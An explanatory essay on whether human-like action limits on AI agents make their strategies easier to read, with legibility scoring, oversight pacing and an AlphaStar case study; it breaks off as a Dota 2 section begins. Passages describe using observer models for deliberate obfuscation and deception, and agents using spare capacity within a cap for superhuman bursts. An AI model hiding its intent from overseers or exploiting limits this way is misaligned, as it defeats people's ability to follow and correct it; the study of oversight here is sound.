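# Human-like action constraints on AI agents: do they make strategies easier to read, and what do they cost?

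## What action constraints are and what it means to read a strategy

An action constraint is a limit on how often, how fast or how abruptly an artificial agent may act. It does not change the agent's goals or knowledge. Developers of game-playing programs have imposed such limits mainly to make games against people fair, since a program that issues thirty commands a second can beat a person without a better plan. Robot engineers use them mainly to protect hardware, because a controller that keeps reversing its commands wears out motors and gears.

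Such limits may have the side benefit of making an agent easier to read. If it acts at roughly human pace, people watching it might work out what it is aiming at, guess what it will do next, and stop it in time if the plan is bad. This is not obvious, and much depends on which limit the developer imposes and what "reading" a strategy means.

### Agents, policies and the speed gap

Most of the agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the basic loop. The agent chooses an action, the environment (a game, a simulator or the physical world) returns an observation and a reward, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. The reward is a single number that measures how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the agent to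 increase its total reward over time. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with no part labelled as the plan, so someone who wants to know the plan mostly has to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

People watching an agent play would like to infer its strategy, the plan that ties many moves together, such as which army to build and when to attack. Execution is the carrying out of individual moves, such as steering one unit through a fight. An agent rewarded for winning gets the same reward whether it wins through strategy or execution, so it will learn to rely on execution wherever that wins games.

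Machines have a large advantage in reaction speed. Many video games run at 60 frames a second, or about 17 milliseconds (ms) a frame. The battle game Dota 2 runs at 30 steps a second, so a program could in theory act every 33 ms, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) put the average person's visual reaction time at about 250 ms, or 15 frames at 60 frames a second, and take 200 ms (12 frames) as the fastest plausible human reaction.

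The 250 ms figure is a convention more than a constant. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the delay added by the monitor and mouse. Results in the other large studies it lists range from 233 to 397 ms, and the largest, with over 107,000 participants, found 261 ms. Equipment may explain part of that spread, since computer delays can add as much as 100 ms. These studies all measured simple reactions, in which people give one fixed response to one signal. A player who has to recognise an attack and choose a response needs longer. An agent held to 250 ms therefore still reacts to every event in a match about as fast as a person who is waiting to press a button.

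### Where a constraint acts

Under a hard cap, software between the agent and the game lets through no more than a set number of commands in a given period. DeepMind used one on AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The usual unit is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player issues in a minute. Effective actions per minute (EPM), as reported by the game, leaves out repeated or idle commands. Frame skip is a cruder limit, in which the agent observes and acts only on every nth frame. A frame skip of two still allows 1,800 APM in a game running at 60 frames per second, while Firoiu and colleagues estimate that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

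A reaction delay is built into the environment. Firoiu and colleagues place each action the agent chooses at the back of a queue of length d, and the game executes the action at the front, so every action happens d steps late. With a frame skip of f, the delay is d × f frames, plus an average of (f − 1)/2 frames for events that fall between observations. A delay of five steps with a frame skip of three therefore averages 16 frames, or about 267 ms. This is hard for the agent because it must choose an action for a situation it has not yet seen. To know the full state, it must also track the actions already in the queue, which multiplies the number of distinct situations by the number of available actions raised to the power d. With 30 possible actions and a delay of five steps, that factor is about 24 million.

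A penalty discourages undesirable behaviour during training by subtracting from the reward, but it doesn't forbid that behaviour. In robotics, it is usually a smoothness penalty, which lowers the reward when the agent changes its action sharply over time or between similar situations. One simple version replaces the reward r with r − λ‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖², where a(t) is the action at time t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can still learn to move abruptly when doing so earns more reward than the penalty subtracts, and nothing enforces smoothness after training.

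Some human-like constraints are unintended. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) discusses "sticky actions", where an Atari game environment sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the new one. The designers of sticky actions wanted enough randomness to stop agents from memorising winning sequences of button presses, but the method also rules out inhumanly quick reactions.

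These limits restrict different things, and the differences matter a good deal to someone watching. An agent with a 250 ms delay can still send thirty commands a second, each based on information a quarter of a second old. An agent capped at 400 actions per minute (APM) can respond to an event within a single frame if it has not used up its allowance. An arm constrained to move smoothly can still move fast.

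### What it means to read behaviour

Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the one on the right. If its hand goes straight there, it moves as anyone who knew the target would expect. But for much of the way it could also be reaching for the left cup, so a watcher who doesn't know the target has to wait to find out. If the hand first swings out to the right, the watcher can identify the target early, though few people would have predicted that motion.

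Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, use cases like this one to draw a formal distinction between legibility and predictability. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two inferences run in opposite directions, from action to goal and from goal to action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare them to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others but use their habitual scrawl in a diary. The scrawl is less legible but still predictable, because a friend who opened the diary would expect it.

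Researchers have never fully agreed on the vocabulary. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, complained that researchers were using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use "explicability" for how well a plan matches what an observer expects. They call a plan predictable when its first steps leave few ways to finish it, so even a bizarre first step can make a plan very predictable if only one continuation remains. Roboticists, including Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, have tended to keep the older sense of "predictable", in which behavior matches what the observer expects. Pagliarani and colleagues also point out that a legible goal does not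 guarantee predictable motion, because an arm whose target is plain can still jitter or replan abruptly on the way.

Human-likeness, the degree to which people take the behaviour for a person's, is different from legibility. People often hide their intentions from each other. A feint in a strategy game is human-like, and it works because the opponent misreads it. The exaggerated reach for the cup is legible, though most people don't pick up a cup that way.

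"Interpretability" causes the most confusion because two research communities use the word differently. In machine learning, as Persiani and Hellström (2026) explain in *The Mirror Agent Model*, it usually means that an expert can understand a system's decisions by inspecting its mechanisms. Interpretable behaviour means that an ordinary observer can tell what the agent intends by watching it. An agent can have either property without the other. For example, a robot's goal may be obvious to a child even when the engineer who trained its network can't understand how the network works.

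Oversight is people's ability to notice, judge and correct what an agent does in time for it to matter. It requires understanding, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer also needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and a practical way to change what happens. Without these, approval is little more than a formality. For example, a person may correctly predict that a robot arm will swing through the space where someone is standing but have no way to stop it.

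### Scoring legibility

Of these properties legibility has the most developed measure. Dragan and Srinivasa start from a model of the observer, who assumes that the robot moves efficiently toward whatever goal it has. At each moment the observer asks how far the motion so far has reduced the cost of reaching each candidate goal. In symbols, with S the start, Q the current position and V(S, G) the least cost of getting from S to goal G,

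P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) · exp[V(S, G) − V(Q, G)]

where P(G) is whatever the observer believed beforehand. Take path length as the cost, and put the two cups ten units from the hand in directions 15 degrees apart. After four units straight toward the right cup, the hand is 6.00 units from it and 6.22 from the left one, and the observer's probability for the right cup has crept from 0.50 to 0.56. If the hand instead spends those four units on a line 15 degrees to the outside of the right cup, the distances are 6.22 and 6.83 and the probability is 0.65. The hand is further from its target, and its target is clearer.

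The legibility score averages this probability over the whole motion and gives early moments more weight:

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(true goal | motion up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

For continuous motion, the sums become integrals. A common weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration. With four moments, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A direct path and one that bends early might then compare as follows.

| Moment | Weight | Probability of true goal, direct path | Probability of true goal, path that bends early |
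|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Third | 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Last | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **0.73** |

The direct path scores (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 10 = 0.60, and the bending path scores 7.29 ÷ 10, or about 0.73. Both leave the observer nearly certain by the end. The bending path leads by 0.25 at both the second and third moments, but the lead at the second counts 1.5 times as much because it comes earlier. This weighting is useful if the observer may need to act on the answer.

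Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that in some layouts the score keeps rising as the path strays further from the direct one. A real observer would eventually conclude that the robot was broken or had some other goal, so they limit how inefficient the path may become. The underlying problem is that the model's observer considers only a fixed list of goals. This is harmless with two cups but a serious restriction for strategies in a complex game, where an agent may be pursuing a plan that no spectator has thought of. The probability on that plan then stays at zero however expressively the agent moves.

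The method extends beyond reaching. Persiani and Hellström replace goals with policies, so the observer infers which of several policies produced the actions seen so far. In principle, a spectator could apply the same method to a StarCraft match, with "early attack" and "long build-up" in place of the two cups.

### How a constraint might help an observer

One way action constraints could make strategies easier to read is by removing those that depend on superhuman execution. If an agent can dodge every shot, its best plan may be to send a few fragile units into a fight that any person would lose, and a spectator will think the plan is a mistake until it works. Firoiu and colleagues hoped that human limits might lead agents to "more interesting and relatable strategies". Canaan and colleagues note that critics often cite very fast reactions as a reason an agent's play looks artificial. A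 person could carry out the strategies that remain, but people don't already know all of them, so the argument supports a gain in human-likeness better than a gain in legibility.

Slowing events to a pace that people can follow is a different kind of help. It addresses a concern that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so human criticism may come long after it is relevant. Wiener wrote that control over machines may be nullified "by the very slowness of our human actions", as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit the wall. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes much the same point about present-day software agents, whose superhuman speed and scale make them hard to monitor in real time and override.

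At 1,800 APM, an agent issues a command every 33 ms, so seven or eight go by in the time a person takes to react to one. At 400 APM, a professional's pace, the interval is 150 ms, which is still shorter than a simple human reaction. A cap at the level of the best human players therefore does not let anyone follow an agent command by command, though it may let them follow groups of commands, as spectators do with human professionals. A supervisor probably gains more from a pause at the right place than from an even slowdown, and recent proposals for software agents take this approach. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) suggests pausing an agent before consequential decisions take effect, or holding back later work until a person has finished evaluating the earlier work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)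 likewise proposes human decisions at defined points rather than human approval of every action in a long chain.

A constraint might also help by limiting how many actions an agent can take, which would make each one more informative. Firoiu and colleagues remark that professionals manage with so few commands because they act only when they need to. An agent that can send commands freely sends many that would fit any plan. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem outside games, where agents produce streams of micro-actions, each of little consequence, with no clear point for a person to step in.

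Bayes' rule shows how limiting an agent's commands could make its strategy easier to read. In an invented example, a spectator thinks an early attack and a long build-up are equally likely, then sees the agent send out a scout. If commands are unlimited, the agent might scout in 90 per cent of attacks and 80 per cent of build-ups, so the sighting raises the probability of an attack from 0.50 to only 0.53. If commands are scarce and scouting matters more for an attack, the rates might be 60 and 20 per cent, and the same sighting raises the probability to 0.75. But scarcity also leaves the spectator fewer actions to learn from. Ten independent clues of the weaker kind would together give odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of an attack, slightly better than the 3 to 1 from the single stronger clue. The gain is therefore surest for an observer who could not have kept up with all ten.

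### The case against

Action constraints limit how quickly and precisely an agent acts, but not how it reasons. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board, so it had no advantage in speed or dexterity. Move 37 of one game still surprised the experts, and commentators argued over whether it was creative or a product of clever programming. Canaan and colleagues distinguish fairness of output, which covers reaction speed and precision, from fairness of input, experience, knowledge and computing power. Action constraints address only fairness of output. An agent keeps its thousands of years of practice and its ability to search far ahead, and the constraints will not remove any strangeness in its strategy that comes from those sources.

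A constraint could even make an agent's reasoning harder to see. An agent with a reaction delay has to act on a prediction of what the situation will be when its action takes effect. A spectator therefore sees it respond to events that have not happened yet, and some of them never happen.

Behaviour can look familiar while its purpose stays hidden. The straight reach for the cup is a familiar motion, but for most of its length an observer can infer little about the target from it. An agent could use such ambiguity deliberately. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the model of an observer's mind that helps a robot make itself clear works equally well for obfuscation and deception. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) treats legibility as adjustable, so a designer can make motion ambiguous on purpose. Human-likeness may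 add to the risk, because a spectator who takes an agent for a person will attribute a person's reasons to it, perhaps wrongly.

Wiener also supports this view. He wrote that automation deprives the designer and the operator of an effective understanding of "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". In one of his examples, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Events moved slowly enough for a person to follow, but the owner lacked the information he needed to act in time.

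The objection is strong against the idea that a human pace reveals an agent's reasons. It barely affects the more modest claim that a pause gives people time, as long as they have something useful to look at during the pause. For any particular agent, the disagreement is about how much of the difficulty in reading it comes from speed and how much from unfamiliar reasoning. In Go, the difficulty came entirely from unfamiliar reasoning, but in a fighting game, where exchanges last a fraction of a second, speed may account for most of it.

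### Measuring what a constraint costs

Capability cost is the performance an agent loses under a constraint, compared with the same agent trained without it. The clean way to measure it is to train several copies of the agent that differ only in the constraint. Firoiu and colleagues train agents with delays from zero upward. Persiani and Hellström raise the weight of a legibility term from zero and record performance and legibility at each setting. The second design is more useful here because it shows how much performance the agent loses for each increase in legibility.

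Comparisons between constrained and unconstrained agents can mislead in several ways. Capping the actions of an agent that trained without a cap measures the immediate loss in performance, much of which the agent might recover with practice. Constrained agents may also learn more slowly, so a gap after a fixed amount of training can reflect slower learning as well as a lower limit on performance. Against a weak opponent, both versions may win nearly every game, which would hide the constraint's effect. A victory over human professionals shows that a constrained agent is still strong, but not how much stronger it would have been without the constraint.

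Outside games, the loss may be something other than a lower score. Canaan and colleagues note that a high rate of action, though unfair in a match, could be extremely desirable in practical work that calls for it. For software agents, *Regulating AI Agents* warns that effective oversight can undermine their ability to operate autonomously, which is much of the reason for deploying them. A fair estimate of that loss would include the hours people spend on review and the time the agent spends waiting for it.

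## StarCraft II: AlphaStar with capped actions and a limited camera

StarCraft II is a strategy game, usually for two players, in which each tries to destroy all of the other's buildings. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to spend on more workers, new buildings, research and an army. Both players act at the same time, so the opponent keeps building while a player stops to think. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and has to send out scouts to learn what the other is planning. Players also choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different plans.

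Players call the management of the economy and the army "macro", which roughly matches strategy, and the control of individual units in a fight "micro", which roughly matches execution. Good micro can let a smaller army win a battle, for instance by pulling each damaged unit back just before it dies, and a program can do this with dozens of units at once. But earlier StarCraft programs lost to strong amateurs despite issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

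Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar, which was much better at strategy than those programs. DeepMind tested it against people under one set of limits in December 2018 and a much tighter set in 2019.

### The 2018 version: slow on average, fast in battle

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, while TLO normally played Zerg.

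This version received the game's data as a list of units and could see everything its units saw, anywhere on the map, without moving a camera. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a commentary on the matches, says its actions were capped at 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a full minute. DeepMind reported in its January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that the agent averaged 277 APM against MaNa's 390 and took 350 ms on average to react. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed.

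Many viewers disagreed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the claim against the replay files, which list every command each player gave. In the second game against MaNa, the totals seemed to support DeepMind. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to his 615. (The replay software leaves out some kinds of action, including camera movements, so these figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's.)

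The two players' bursts were made of very different actions. MaNa peaked early in the game, when little was happening, by switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game, as it moved units into position, concentrated fire on vulnerable enemies and used a special ability to lift other enemies off the ground. It had plenty of actions left for the fight because it had used few in the quiet stretches.

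To measure human speed in combat, Korzekwa sampled about ten bursts from each of the five MaNa games and each of 15 other games between professionals. About half the bursts were the fastest in their game, and the rest came from combat. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in it, and one won a game with a combat peak of only 215. Excluding repeated clicks and orders to production buildings, he could not confidently say that any of them had passed 400 to 450 APM in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat in 14 cases across the five MaNa games, and more than 500 in six of those.

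Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the result and was probably why it won. He acknowledged that he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, that he is not an expert player, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters because the bins are only five seconds long. But the difference between the agent's combat bursts and the professionals' is large, and these errors seem unlikely to account for all of it.

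The cap allowed such bursts because it limited the total number of actions over a period of time. A rate of 600 APM over five seconds is 50 actions, and the agent could use them all in one fight. The game's counter can also record one agent action as up to three, according to DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), so 50 agent actions in five seconds could show up as 1,800 APM. This would explain why viewers saw readings of 900 and even 1,500 for an agent with a supposed limit of 600.

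Speed also affected which strategies worked. Irpan writes that AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, an early Protoss unit that shoots from a distance and can jump in and out of a fight. Players usually counter Stalkers with a sturdier unit called the Immortal. MaNa had Immortals in the fourth game, but AlphaStar's Stalkers wore them down until none were left. The agent sometimes seemed to Irpan to be building Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense".

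That army was a mistake by human standards, but someone who had watched a few games could have guessed that more Stalkers were coming. The 2018 version's choice of units was therefore fairly predictable but hard to understand.

### The 2019 limits

The 2019 version played all three races, using a separate neural network for each. It competed on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which of their games were against AlphaStar. The final version won 61 of its last 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

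DeepMind worked out the new limits with professional players and with Blizzard, the game's publisher. The cap was 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window, or 264 a minute. Moving the camera counted as an action. One agent action can count as three on the game's counter, so a spectator could see up to 792 actions per minute (APM).

The new cap mainly reduced bursts. Over a full minute the limit fell from 300 actions to 264, a cut of 12 per cent, but over five seconds it fell from 50 to 22, a cut of 56 per cent. The cap still didn't limit the agent's speed within the five seconds. The game advances in steps of 45 ms, so an agent that acted on every step could use all 22 actions in 990 ms, a rate of about 1,320 a minute, and then do nothing for four seconds. Irpan had suggested limits over periods as short as one second, which would have prevented this.

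Two delays slowed AlphaStar's reactions. In live games, its actions took effect about 110 ms after the observation they were based on. The agent also chose in advance how long to wait before observing again, on average 370 ms and sometimes several seconds. If every wait were 370 ms, an event would go unnoticed for 185 ms on average and get a response after about 295 ms. The true average is higher because more events fall within the long waits. AlphaStar's average reaction was therefore slower than the 231 ms Woods and colleagues measured for people pressing a button. But when an event happened just before an observation, the agent could respond in about 110 ms, much faster than a person can.

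An average wait of 370 ms also gave the agent about 162 chances to act per minute, 61 per cent of what the cap allowed. The cap therefore left it room to act faster than usual during a fight.

Vinyals and colleagues compared the agent with its human opponents in effective actions per minute (EPM).

| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
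| | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average is now 3 to 13 per cent above the human average, while its peaks are well below the human peaks, which reverses the pattern of 2018. The human maximums are a poor guide to what hands can do in a battle, because a player can hold down one key to order dozens of new units. Korzekwa notes that with the right settings a keyboard can repeat a command more than 100 times a second. Such repeats probably explain the figure of 4,166 for Zerg, whose players produce units in large batches.

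The table also doesn't separate combat from the rest of the game, the distinction that mattered in 2018. Korzekwa checked some Battle.net replays that players had shared because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. In those replays the agent peaked at 380 APM, outside combat. He studied these games less carefully than the earlier ones, but they suggest that the superhuman bursts had gone.

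### What the cap cost

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the cap by training agents under different caps and rating them with Elo, a scale on which a bigger gap between two ratings means a more lopsided match. The scale starts at 0 for an agent that never acts, and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603. The last column below is calculated from each gap using the paper's formula.

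| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo | Expected win rate of the standard agent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 73% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 58% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58% |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 | 59% |

The formula for the probability that a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

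Vinyals and colleagues' formula converts a rating gap into the higher-rated agent's expected win rate, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/400)). The 395-point gap between the standard cap and a tenth of it gives 73 per cent, and the 148-point gap between the standard cap and no cap gives 59 per cent. Chess ratings use 10 in place of e, which would give 91 and 70 per cent. The normal curve that Vinyals and colleagues give as an approximation to their formula yields 84 and 64 per cent. The order of the agents is therefore more reliable than the exact win rates.

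Most of AlphaStar's strength in this test did not depend on acting quickly. An agent limited to 132 actions a minute was only four points weaker than one allowed 264. Even at 26 actions a minute, about one every two seconds, the agent rated far above the built-in bot.

Loosening the cap made the agent weaker, which Vinyals and colleagues did not expect. An uncapped agent can play any game a capped agent can, so the best possible uncapped agent must be at least as good, and the loss must come from training. The researchers guess that an agent with more actions devotes more of its training to refining micro and less to learning diverse strategies.

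Irpan had proposed much the same test after the 2018 matches. If relying on Stalker control kept AlphaStar from learning stronger strategies, he wrote, tighter limits should force it to learn something new. The ratings fit that idea, but they measure only strength. Confirming it would require comparing the strategies that agents learned under each cap.

The experiment was also much simpler than the full game, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. AlphaStar's full training used a "league", a growing pool of agents that included specialists trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The cap experiment left out those specialists and stopped after 10 billion training steps, by which point a main agent would have added only about five copies of itself to the pool. With longer training, an uncapped agent might have learned the diverse strategies too and then overtaken the others.

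The choice of test opponents may also have favoured the standard cap. They were early Protoss agents from the full league, which ran under AlphaStar's normal limits, and agents trained to follow set strategies. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so chance in the matches matters little. But each cap has only one rating, and a second training run might have come out differently. The drop at a tenth of the cap is large enough to take seriously. The 129-point drop at double the cap is less certain, though the similar result with no cap makes it more believable.

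Vinyals and colleagues also tested the cap on an agent trained only to imitate people, by having it play against itself under different limits. The standard cap did not reduce the agent's performance, because it had learned to act at a human pace and gained little from extra actions.

### What the camera cost

People see one part of the StarCraft map in detail at a time and follow the rest on a small overview. The 2019 agent had a similar restriction. It received lists of units instead of pictures, but it lacked some information about enemy units outside its camera view, and it could take certain actions, such as placing a building, only inside the view. It still had some advantages over people, because it could select any group of its units wherever they were and choose target locations outside the camera view more precisely than a person can.

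Agents that had only learned from human games won 87 per cent of their games against the built-in elite bot with the limited camera and 96 per cent without it. This is little evidence of how much the camera hinders a fully trained agent, because the bot is a weak opponent and these agents had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

DeepMind's January announcement described two agents trained against its league for seven days, one with a limited camera and one without. The camera agent ended up almost as strong. MaNa then beat it in an exhibition game, the 2018 version's only loss to a professional, by repeatedly exploiting a flaw in how it managed its units. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training both contributed to the loss. He noticed that this agent split its forces less readily and handled events on opposite sides of the map less well.

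Unlike an action cap, a limited camera forces the agent to choose where to look, so a spectator who can see its view could learn what it is attending to. If the camera keeps returning to a quiet corner of the map, an attack there may be coming. This benefit is plausible, but neither of DeepMind's comparisons tested it, because both measured only how well the agents played.

### Whether the play became easier to read

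Vinyals and colleagues studied strength and fairness and did not test whether people could work out AlphaStar's plans. Other researchers have studied how people explain the behaviour of StarCraft agents, but the evidence for AlphaStar itself is mostly comments from professional players.

TLO gave the most detailed assessment. He found the 2019 version very different from the one he had lost to. He said its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that the agent felt "very fair" overall. His opinion is useful because he had played the earlier version and knew the game at the highest level. But he also helped design the limits and co-authored the paper, so he was partly judging his own work. He was also commenting on fairness, and a fair agent's plans can still be hard to read.

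He said that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar no longer always caught all of them, and he attributed this to the limited camera. A player who knows this can predict when the agent is likely to miss something, so the camera limit made the agent modestly more predictable.

Other professionals found the 2019 strategies strange. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised DeepMind, credited AlphaStar with the speed of the best professionals but called its gameplay "unimaginably unusual". MaNa said the caps and the camera now made for "compelling games", but that the agent's strategies differed from those of human players. After losing in 2018 to the earlier version, which was capable of superhuman bursts of speed, he had said it had "a very human style of gameplay". DeepMind chose which comments to publish, and Schwimer's comment and MaNa's earlier one were about different agents, so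 this isn't a controlled comparison. But the comments don't support the idea that a tighter cap makes strategy more familiar.

The games on Battle.net accidentally tested whether AlphaStar could pass for a person. At least some of the time it could during a game, though it did things that made little sense to anyone who looked closely. Korzekwa describes a Dutch player called Lowko who noticed his opponent behaving oddly towards the end of a match. He saw only in the replay that it had behaved oddly throughout. For instance, the agent never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that practically every strong player uses to select units. Other suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped themselves behind their own buildings or kept using failing tactics. DeepMind halted one round of testing after 50 games because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised.

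If Vinyals and colleagues are right about why the cap helped, it may even have made AlphaStar harder to predict. A spectator has only one plan to consider when an agent wins every game with Stalkers. If the agent has five good plans, the spectator must work out which one it is following, though the cap might make each plan easier to understand.

DeepMind's methods would allow a proper test of whether action caps make strategies easier to read. During training, the researchers could give an agent a target strategy taken from a human game, including the first 20 buildings and units to construct, and reward it for following that strategy. They also trained 17 agents on hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush or an early switch to flying units. An experimenter, knowing each agent's intended plan, could train such agents under each cap, stop the recordings every minute and ask viewers to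 pick the plan from a list. The experimenter could then compare the caps using Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, which gives more weight to early correct guesses.

### The effect of learning from people

Any such test would have to deal with AlphaStar's training on human games. The agent first learned to imitate 971,000 replays from players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. Reinforcement learning then penalized it whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitating version. This training towards human play was separate from the action cap and could explain much of what players found human about the agent.

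A second set of ratings from the same simplified setup shows how much the human games mattered.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with target strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games the agent barely learned to play, so this setup could not show whether a competent agent trained with the cap but without replays would still look human. The cap experiment does allow a comparison of agents with and without the cap, because all of them learned from human games and differed only in the cap. If viewers found the uncapped agents harder to follow, the lack of a cap would be the likely reason.

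The replays also affected how the limits worked in practice. DeepMind attributed the 2018 version's modest average APM partly to imitation, since an agent that copies people also copies their pace. Vinyals and colleagues likewise cite the human data to explain why the 2019 version apparently didn't exploit its extra selection abilities. The same penalty would still give an agent with no cap a reason to play at roughly human speed. Removing the cap could have a much larger effect on an agent that had never seen a human game.

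Imitation may have caused some of the trouble in 2018 as well. Boing Boing summarised an argument by the critic Pietikäinen, who pointed out that human players click far more than they need to and that AlphaStar had learned this habit. He suspected that DeepMind had to set a loose cap so that useless clicks would not use up the allowance, and that the agent then learned to use the spare actions for superhuman bursts. He had no inside knowledge of DeepMind's decisions, but the mechanism is plausible. If he is right, a cap based on human totals is too generous for any agent that can learn to drop the wasted clicks.

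### What the limits were for

Commentators on the matches disagreed about the purpose of the limits. One group wanted a fair contest, with the agent held to human levels of speed, precision and attention. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no standard of fairness is generally accepted for real-time games between people and computers. Such a standard would be difficult to set. Even with a record of every command, Korzekwa could not settle on a realistic figure for human speed in combat.

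Others cared less about fairness than about learning something from the result. They wanted limits that ruled out speed as the explanation for a win, so that any victory had to come from better decisions. This doesn't require an exact measure of human ability, because developers can set the limit well below it. The cap experiment suggests that DeepMind could have done so without weakening the agent much, which would have left much less room for dispute. At half the cap, the agent was almost as strong, and its actions would have registered as at most 396 APM on the game's counter.

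A third view was that the limits should push the agent towards varied strategies that are interesting to study, even if the limits don't resemble human ones. One commentator suggested a single long delay of 400 to 500 ms, since perfect clicking helps much less when the agent is acting on information half a second old. Another objected that people had discovered much of the game's strategy by exploiting quirks its designers never planned, so stopping an agent from finding its own quirks would hold it to a rule that human players never faced.

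The third aim is the most relevant to understanding an agent's strategy, but a game that is useful to study afterwards can still be confusing to watch live.

Irpan thought much of the anger in 2018 came from a broken promise. DeepMind had said the agent acted within human limits, and viewers took this to mean it would play like a very good professional. He believed they would have accepted thousands of APM if DeepMind had never made the claim, and he saw the same reaction to the Dota 2 agent OpenAI Five. Human-like limits can therefore lead people to expect human-like behaviour even when they know the agent is a machine.

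People also disagreed about whether hand speed, which an APM cap restricts, is what mainly limits human players. Some commentators argued that deciding what to do is harder, since a player in a battle has to notice which units are in danger before saving any of them. Korzekwa's figures partly support this. Professionals reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually only 200 to 350 in it, so their hands could move faster than they did in battle. Some of that difference comes from the hands, because a precise click takes longer than pressing the same key again. Korzekwa also padded one of his own games with pointless commands. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

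If deciding is the main bottleneck, a cap on actions doesn't remove the agent's larger advantage. AlphaStar could weigh the position and health of every unit in view before each of its 22 actions, and no spectator can do that in a few seconds. The camera comes closer to limiting thinking because it restricts how much of the game the agent can consider at once, though it limits only what the agent takes in.

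## Dota 2: OpenAI Five with near-human reaction time

The main human-like limit on OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the battle game Dota 2, was a delay of about a fifth of a second between an event and the agent's response. The agent did not have to move a camera and had no separate cap on its actions.

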